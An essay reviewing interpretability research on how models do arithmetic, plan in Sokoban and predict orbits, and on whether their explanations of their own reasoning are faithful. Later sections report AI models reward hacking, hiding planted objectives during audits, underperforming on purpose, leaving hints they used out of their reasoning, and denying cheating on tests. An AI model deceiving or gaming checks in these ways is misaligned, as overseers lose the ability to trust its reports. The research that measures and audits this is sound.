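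In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J and three other models and called the method they found a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and together the neurons give 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted some recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

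The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons first, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%. They acknowledge that their own ideas of what a rule looks like may have influenced the result. They had also thought that the model might get a problem wrong because too few of its rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, which nobody could have learned from the wrong answers alone.

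The two descriptions overlap, since a neuron that responds to every total ending in 4 could count as a rule or as part of a circle that repeats every ten numbers. They differ mainly in whether they treat the parts as carrying out one general procedure.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that small models trained specifically on addition and subtraction work out which digits need a carry, so neither finding means that neural networks can't carry. When the researchers disabled the part of a model responsible for a particular step, the answers changed exactly as expected if the model was using the carrying procedure. Carrying is therefore a serious possibility for any untested model.

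### How Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns of activation that people can often interpret, and worked out which ones influenced the answer.

They found two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for a total near 92. The other path used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but it didn't carry.

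When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method people learn in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the description did not match what the model had done. They explain the mismatch by proposing that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately.

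The model's errors could have cast doubt on this account. An answer that was 10 too high, or 10 too low where no carry was needed, would be hard to explain as a missing carry. Many such answers would have favoured a procedure that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, if someone had thought of it. But errors wouldn't have shown that the two paths ran in parallel, or that one of them grouped numbers near 36 with numbers near 60. The model also made no error on the sum 36 + 59 itself.

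Models also make fewer errors as they improve. GPT-J got 80.5% of 10,000 sums right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the same sums right, which reduces the number of wrong answers from about 1,950 to 200. An investigator can collect more errors by setting harder problems. Levy and Geva gave GPT-4o sums of 20 numbers and found errors similar to those of the smaller model. But a model may not add 20 numbers the way it adds two, so its errors on hard problems are weaker evidence of how it solves easy ones.

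The internal study also found the model using its addition procedure in text that didn't pose an arithmetic problem. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence against a memorised date, because a model that had stored "1995" wouldn't need to add two last digits.

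### A model trained on orbits

A procedure that works on one task may fail on a related one, and the failure can help show what the procedure is. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained only to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

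They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1% of the spread of the positions.

They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a new task. The new task was to give the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is:

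F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the model predicted the rest poorly.

For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the model's predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. Three didn't include distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). As a control, they trained another model on the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law in every sample.

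Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one law. The poor force predictions are a failure of transfer, but the five formulas are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. The control shows that the search finds the right law when the predictions are good. When they are poor, the search still returns a formula, and it may return a different one each time because it is fitting noise, as Laksono said of the equations for Lotto's carpet. To show that the model followed five laws, Vafa and colleagues would need to show that each formula also predicts the model's outputs for new solar systems of the same kind.

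The control also had the advantage of receiving the planets' masses. A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which might have revealed their masses. A planet also makes its sun wobble slightly, but the data recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and even Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. A model that had learned Newton's laws perfectly could therefore calculate a planet's acceleration from its path, but not the force on it.

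This objection explains only part of the failure. A planet's mass is constant, so the predicted force should still have varied with 1/r² along each orbit. For our own solar system, the model could also have estimated each planet's mass from the true forces supplied as examples. Asking for accelerations instead of forces would be a fairer test.

Fine-tuning also complicates the test because it changes the model. It may fail to use a procedure the model already has, or it may replace that procedure. This doesn't always happen. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B sharpened the representations of decimal numbers it already had. To avoid relying on a single task, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model on 100 small artificial tasks, whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The model often gave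 similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

These results count against the idea that the model had a version of Newton's mechanics that it could apply to new tasks. They don't rule out a different general method, such as Kepler's ellipses, which would predict orbits well but be little help with forces. To show that a model relies on rules of thumb, an investigator needs evidence for particular rules.

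### Wrong boards with the right moves

The same researchers came closer to such evidence with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. They trained models on lists of moves alone, and about 90% of the models' top predictions were legal moves. A model could do this by tracking the whole board, or only as much of it as it needs to find a legal move.

A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its wrong board were frequently the same as those on the real one. This error is much more useful than a strange formula for gravity, because one of the two procedures predicts it. A model that tracked only what it needed for the next move should make mistakes mainly where they don't affect that move.

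The strength of this evidence depends on how often a random mistake would leave the legal moves unchanged, since some squares don't affect the next turn. Vafa and colleagues also found that, on new tasks, every model treated two different boards more alike if they had the same legal moves. This supports their explanation, though such boards may also be similar in other ways. Comparing pairs of boards that differ by the same number of squares would help separate the effect of shared legal moves from that of other similarities.

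Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks often learn real regularities, but as fragments, each reliable in a limited area. The Othello results fit that description well. The orbit results are compatible with it, but they would also fit a model that had learned one good method for a problem narrower than Newton's.

### New numbers and new words

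Investigators who can't fine-tune a model can still change the questions. They can keep the wording of a problem and change the numbers, or keep the numbers and change the wording. If the model had memorised the original answer, it should do worse on the new version. How much worse depends on how good it is at problems it hasn't seen:

drop in accuracy = m × (1 − g)

Here m is the share of the original problems whose answers the model has memorised, and g is its accuracy on new problems of the same difficulty. The formula assumes that memorised answers are always right. Suppose a model gets 90% of the original problems right and 75% of the renumbered ones. The drop is 15 points, so m is 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%. A model can therefore have memorised many answers and still show a fairly small drop, because it could have solved many of those problems anyway.

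The test is even less informative with a stronger model. If the model gets 98% of the new problems right, memorising 60% of the old ones would raise its score on them by only 1.2 points. Success on new numbers shows that the model has a procedure that works beyond the original problems, but not that it used this procedure to solve the original ones. Nor does a model's capacity to memorise show that it relied on memory, since, as Freeborn notes, a network able to memorise completely random labels can still generalise well from real ones.

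The new problems must also be as easy as the old ones. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested were less accurate with larger numbers, so replacing small numbers with large ones would lower accuracy even if the model had memorised nothing.

Another complication is that new wording may require an extra step. The question "What month is six months after August?" contains the sum 8 + 6, but answering it also requires converting 14 to February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, put such questions to Llama 3.1 8B. When the number to add was no more than one full cycle, the model answered 82% correctly for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours on a 24-hour clock. Most of its errors were on questions where the answer ran past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December.

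Passing December would be like passing any other month for a model that moved around a circle of months, but a model that added first and converted the total afterwards would need an extra step there. Errors at December therefore favour adding and converting, though they would also fit a model trained on fewer sentences that count past the end of a year.

Feucht and colleagues settled the matter by copying activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, and the model answered 14. When they did the same with questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it gave the right total (30 in this case) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month, though someone who saw only the wrong months might have concluded that it couldn't add.

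Much of this shared addition depended on 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Like GPT-J, the model represents totals on several circles. For a total of 14, the circle that repeats every ten numbers gives 4 and the one that repeats every two gives 0, while larger circles help to determine how large the total is. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring answers.

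Changing the answer through the circles alone took a much stronger intervention. The researchers had to make the circles about ten times stronger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of them work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues also warn against assuming that other models work this way. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than today's leading models, which may not make the same mistakes.

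The same model failed when Feucht and colleagues asked for the calculation explicitly, as addition that restarts at 7, 12 or 24. The interventions show that it hadn't memorised its answers about months, although failure on a reworded question is usually taken as a sign of memorisation. Failing on a new wording shows that some step depends on the wording, but that step may be reading the question or converting the total.

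An investigator who can only ask questions could test the steps separately by asking for 8 + 6, and then asking which month comes fourteenth, counting from January and starting again after December. If the model gets only the first right, the original error more likely came from the conversion from number to month, although the model may not take the same steps when it answers the whole question at once.

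## Behavioural claims checked by looking inside the model

Nobody can check Hockney and Falco's account against van Eyck's actual method, but investigators can sometimes check their account of how an AI system works. They can draw a conclusion from the system's behaviour and then look inside it, or they can study a system in which someone else has planted a method for them to find.

### Signs of planning in Sokoban

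Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle impossible, and playing well seems to require thinking ahead.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a neural network to solve puzzles by trial and error, without giving it a model of the rules or a procedure for trying out future moves. Before each move, the network passes its internal state through the same three layers three times. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of a set of puzzles it had not seen.

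The researchers deliberately defined planning by its effects, not by what happens inside the network, and looked for three signs of it. The first was success in new situations. The network had trained on puzzles with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% when there were seven. The second was learning from little data. After training on only 10,000 puzzles, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new puzzles than on those it had practised, while a smaller network did 33.5 points worse. The third was making good use of extra time. When the researchers held the player still for up to ten steps at the start, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles, but a simpler type of network didn't improve.

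The first two signs are good evidence against memorised solutions, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also work on new puzzles. The gain from extra time is more specific evidence, because a network that fixes its answer on the first pass shouldn't benefit from more passes over the same board. The gain could still have other causes. For example, each pass mostly combines information from neighbouring squares, so extra passes might only allow information about a distant wall to affect the choice of move.

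### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same type and looked for plans in its activations. They guessed that a plan might consist of two sets of arrows on the board, one showing how the player will next step onto each square and the other showing which way a box will next leave it. A square that the player or a box won't use again would have no arrow in the corresponding set.

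To look for the arrows, they trained probes that each read the 32 activations for a single square. A probe with five possible answers has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that read the board instead of the activations did far worse, which is further evidence that the network had computed the arrows and the probes were only reading them.

The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately. Extra time therefore gives the network a better plan, which explains the behavioural sign that Guez and colleagues had found. During training,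 the network began to benefit from extra time around when its plans became readable.

A readable plan might still have no effect on what the player does. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the network take the long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right arrow to the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the network then solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with patterns from untrained, random probes. The success rates on 200 puzzles of each kind were:

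| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% success rate for the box's route is more convincing than the higher rates for the player's route, because the trained patterns worked about 20 times as often as the random ones. For the player's route in the same layer, they worked less than four times as often. Random patterns changed the player's route about 30% of the time, and in the third layer their results varied so widely that at least one of the five must have worked on more than two-thirds of the puzzles. With only two routes, anything that steers the network away from the short one may make it take the long one.

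These puzzles were specially built. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used much harder ones and changed single steps of the plan. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, but changing the player's worked only 7.1% of the time. The figure for boxes rises to 82.5% if an attempt counts as successful when any of the three other directions works. They justify this second figure by arguing that the network resists pushes that would trap a box. That may be true, but three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the higher figure adds little evidence.

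They also found that, early in a puzzle, the network sometimes moves the player in circles, although every step reduces its reward. The plan inside the network changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the network had learned to waste moves to gain time to plan. An observer could have noticed the circling and guessed the reason, but would have needed access to the plan to check that guess.

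### How the network builds a plan

A network can have a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as producing several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network compared plans this way, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search explicitly.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same network more closely and gave a different account of how it works. The study looked at the network's channels, which are grids of activations with one value for each square of the board, and identified 59 of the 96 channels as storing routes. One, for example, is active wherever a box will move right. The network's weights extend each route one square at a time from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase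 it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the other.

This is much closer to search than the earlier work suggested. A failed attempt to find something inside a network, like a missing document, is weak evidence of absence unless the attempt was likely to succeed.

The account of the channels also passed some demanding tests. Clearing the memory of the 59 route channels cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also reasoned that stronger weights should keep longer routes stable. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. This was a single puzzle and they could choose the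 multiplier, but the board was far larger than any in the network's training. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

Guez and colleagues were therefore right that the network had learned to plan. Their tests could not have shown that it builds routes from both ends, or that obstacles erase those routes. One success also does not show how reliable such inferences are in general. Researchers looked inside this type of network because it behaved as if it planned. To estimate how often such inferences are wrong, they would need to look inside many other networks that behave the same way.

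### Auditing models with a planted secret

In a blind audit, one group trains a hidden aim or flaw into a model and another group tries to find it. The audit therefore has a ground truth (a correct answer known independently of the method under test), unlike the dispute about van Eyck's chandelier.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams with different levels of access audit a language model that had been trained to conceal its objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the models' answers alone weren't enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

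Four teams are too few to separate the value of access from the skill of the people using it, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model from Meta, each in four ways, to make 56 models. Some behaviours were obvious, such as flattering the user, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

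With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. In this tool, a second AI model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This tended to bring out things the audited model had learned to hide.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less than the text-completion tool. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the agent reached 86.6% with the text-completion tool. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

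One reason is that the agent had to interpret what the tools showed it. Some of the models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. A tool that lists active features pointed to the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool helped in other cases. With it, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, although it detected the bias in 15 runs with the text-completion tool. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of internal evidence, so the ranking of the two kinds of access could change.

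The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find planted behaviours would also help to find those that arise naturally.

### False alarms

The agent in *AuditBench* finished each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. A successful investigation could therefore include nine wrong guesses, so the success rate is a poor measure of how far to trust a single guess. The model's answers can also cause false alarms. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that models with no planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers too.

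A good measurement of false alarms comes from Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor such as age, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without being told which ones had flaws. It could invent patients and read each model's predictions for them, but couldn't see inside the models.

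It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. However, it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the clean models. A report of a problem was therefore almost worthless as evidence that a model was flawed, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.875, or about 1.1.

Checking the reports made them more useful. Liu and Yang tested each reported problem on the model itself and counted it only if it was large enough on average. The planted flaw was first on the auditor's list in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models. In the clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of 24 audits. A first-listed problem that passes the check is therefore nearly four times as likely in a flawed model as in a clean one.

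Of the 1,089 reports that could be checked, 60% failed, usually because the effect was real but too small, or applied only to some patients. In 15% of the reports, the checks found no trace of what the auditor described.

Liu and Yang wrote a program that found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it to look for those three kinds. The auditor's instructions also named the three kinds, so its success doesn't show what it would find without being told what to look for.

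Access to the weights made little difference. For two of the models, both neural networks, the auditor also wrote formulas to reproduce the predictions. These fitted almost equally well with access to the weights (R² = 0.951) and without it (R² = 0.947). Liu and Yang's earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reached the same conclusion for simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights, provided the auditor had a calculation tool.

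This doesn't conflict with the Sokoban results, because the medical audits examined what a model predicts, while the Sokoban researchers studied how a network chooses its moves. Enough well-chosen queries can establish what a model predicts without establishing how it reaches those predictions. For example, the auditor's formulas fitted one type of model, built from hundreds of small decision trees, with an R² of 0.977, although the formulas contained no trees.

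### Many explanations of one small network

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single answer about how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to examine every possible circuit. The network had two inputs, two layers of three units, and one output. Its task was "exclusive or", which means outputting 1 if exactly one input is 1.

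There are several ways to work this out. One procedure asks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and answers 1 if both statements are true. Another asks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either statement is true. The intermediate steps differ, but the answers don't:

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | Answer |
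|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In their first test, Méloux and colleagues ran each part of the network with everything else removed and found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly. They then tried to match each unit in a circuit to a logical step that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations of this kind, for a total of about 45,500.

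For the second test, the researchers started with two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that might carry out their steps. A place passed if changing its activations always changed the output exactly as the procedure predicted. They found 159 ways of matching a procedure to the network that passed, including at least one for each procedure.

These totals are higher than the number of real disagreements. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A researcher who counts the unit as "on" above 0.3 will conclude that it turns on when at least one input is 1. A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.7 will conclude that it turns on only when both are. Both descriptions are true, but they count as different readings. Some of the 85 circuits may also be a smaller working circuit with a few harmless parts added.

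The second test is harder to dismiss because interventions are supposed to show which procedure a network follows, and two different procedures passed. The nine pinpricks in van Eyck's drawing are similarly ambiguous, since they could come from his own compass or a later copyist's.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units in each layer from two to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. That gives some reason to hope that large models that do many tasks will be less ambiguous. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

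### Ranking explanations or putting them to use

One reply is that when several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi develop standards of this kind for neural networks in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). Simplicity helps, but it doesn't always settle the choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other. If the explanations differ only in which of two matching parts does a job, though, the choice may not matter.

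*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also proposes judging an explanation by how closely its steps match the model's activations at each layer. This standard is stricter than requiring the same answers, and it could rule out many of the readings that Méloux and colleagues counted. Used alone, it would favour a complete copy of the network, which would match perfectly but explain nothing. An explanation must also be short enough to understand, and this can conflict with matching the model closely. For example, the formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote in Liu and Yang's audit matched the medical models better than an analyst's did, but they typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's.

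Any ranking also depends on how researchers measure the fit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This is more worrying than Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits with different connections did the same computation. The certificates from He and colleagues avoid part of the problem by fixing the claim and the test in advance, but other explanations might also pass.

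The other reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues accept this as reasonable for someone who wants to predict or control a model. Barez and colleagues likewise treat "pragmatic" interpretability research, which aims at useful interventions, as separate from "ambitious" research, which aims at a complete account. A useful explanation can still fail outside the conditions it was tested in, so its usefulness for one purpose isn't a reason to trust it for another.

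The Sokoban network illustrates both replies. Researchers could read its plans through probes or through the route channels, and both predicted its moves. Interventions on the channels worked better, especially for the player's own steps. Taufeeque and colleagues report that these succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probes. They think the probes had also picked up channels that tend to be active alongside the plan. For boxes, the success rates were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. Someone who only wanted to redirect a box could have stopped at the probes, but the probes alone wouldn't have revealed how the network extends a route or abandons a blocked one.

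## What AI models say about their own procedures

No known text by a painter before 1550 describes tracing a projection, so nobody in the Hockney–Falco dispute can quote van Eyck on his own methods. An investigator studying a language model can ask it repeatedly how it got an answer. The replies usually sound reasonable, but they are also outputs of the model and may not describe the method it used. For example, when asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, although it had added them in a different way.

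Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is difficult to check because it requires knowing the process from some other source.

### Planting a hint

One solution is to introduce a known influence on the model's answer. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

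In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention the hints they use. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so detailed reasoning is not evidence of a complete account. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

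Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. Model size explained very little of the variation.

These rates determine how much an investigator learns when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose there was an even chance that the model had used the hint, and that it never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If the reasoning is silent, the chance that the model used the hint falls from 50% to the figure in the last column:

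| Model | Source of rate | Mentions hint when used | Chance it used the hint, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% | 38% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% | 9% |

Not mentioning a hint is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ignored it, but almost no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. A model may also mention a hint only to reject it, and the more often it does this, the weaker the evidence that it ignored the hints it doesn't mention.

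### What counts as a mention

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice in the table, with very different rates. Young thinks the later hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the graders used different criteria.

The criteria matter a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. The last two methods disagreed most about hints that applied social pressure:

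| Hint | Cases | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

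Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a professor favours B, then works through the question separately and arrives at B. It has mentioned the hint but presented the answer as its own. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter grader may not. The choice of grader can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness when graded by the search and panel, but seventh when graded by Claude Sonnet 4.

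Some of the silent cases may be accidents. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, but the experiment counts every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint. If 2% of runs would have switched to that option anyway, about 120 of the 5,976 runs for each kind of hint would be accidental switches. That is nearly a fifth of the cases for the "gave this answer before" hint, but less than 4% of those for the leaked answer key. Removing the accidents would raise Claude Sonnet 4's figure for the "gave this answer before" hint from 35.5% to about 44%, still the lowest of the five.

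All these hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Acknowledgment rates measured with misleading hints may therefore be much too high for helpful ones.

Most users see the final answer, and some services don't show the reasoning at all. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the reasoning and the answer for keywords related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Two features of the study weaken this as evidence of concealment. The prompt asked the model to select one option, so the model had little reason to discuss the hint in a short answer. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consistent",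 "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear in long reasoning without referring to the hint.

Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* describes a model that answers "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. One such pair could be a simple mistake, but if a model leaned towards "yes" on many pairs and its reasoning always cited facts about X and Y, the reasoning would be leaving out something that affected the answers.

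Asking a model afterwards what it did can be just as unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detection program may have missed some cases. AISI could compare the denials with records of what the models had done, without which it could not have told false denials from truthful answers.

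### When the model needs its working

A good objection to the hint experiments is that they test written reasoning where the model needs it least, since a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings by Emmons and colleagues and by the evaluator METR that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it.

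A researcher can test whether a model depends on its written working by altering the working and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model multiplies 4,736 by 8,529 by writing out four partial products and adding them. The researcher raises one of them by 1,000 and lets the model continue. If the final answer also rises by 1,000, the model was using that line. If the answer stays the same, the model either did not use the line or corrected the error.

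*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes experiments in which a model's written reasoning influenced its answer more when the problem required heavier computation and when the model had been trained specifically for reasoning. Even then, the influence came from narrow stretches of the text, and the answer often didn't depend on the rest. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* adds that models can continue writing long after they have settled on an answer.

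When a model needs its written working to reach an answer, that working is more like Canaletto's sketchbook than a painter's account of his methods. Canaletto drew the sketches to use them, so they are evidence of how he worked whether or not he wanted to explain it. But they don't show everything he did, and a model's working is also incomplete. If a model wrote out four partial products to multiply two numbers, they would show how it split up the problem but not how it calculated each product.

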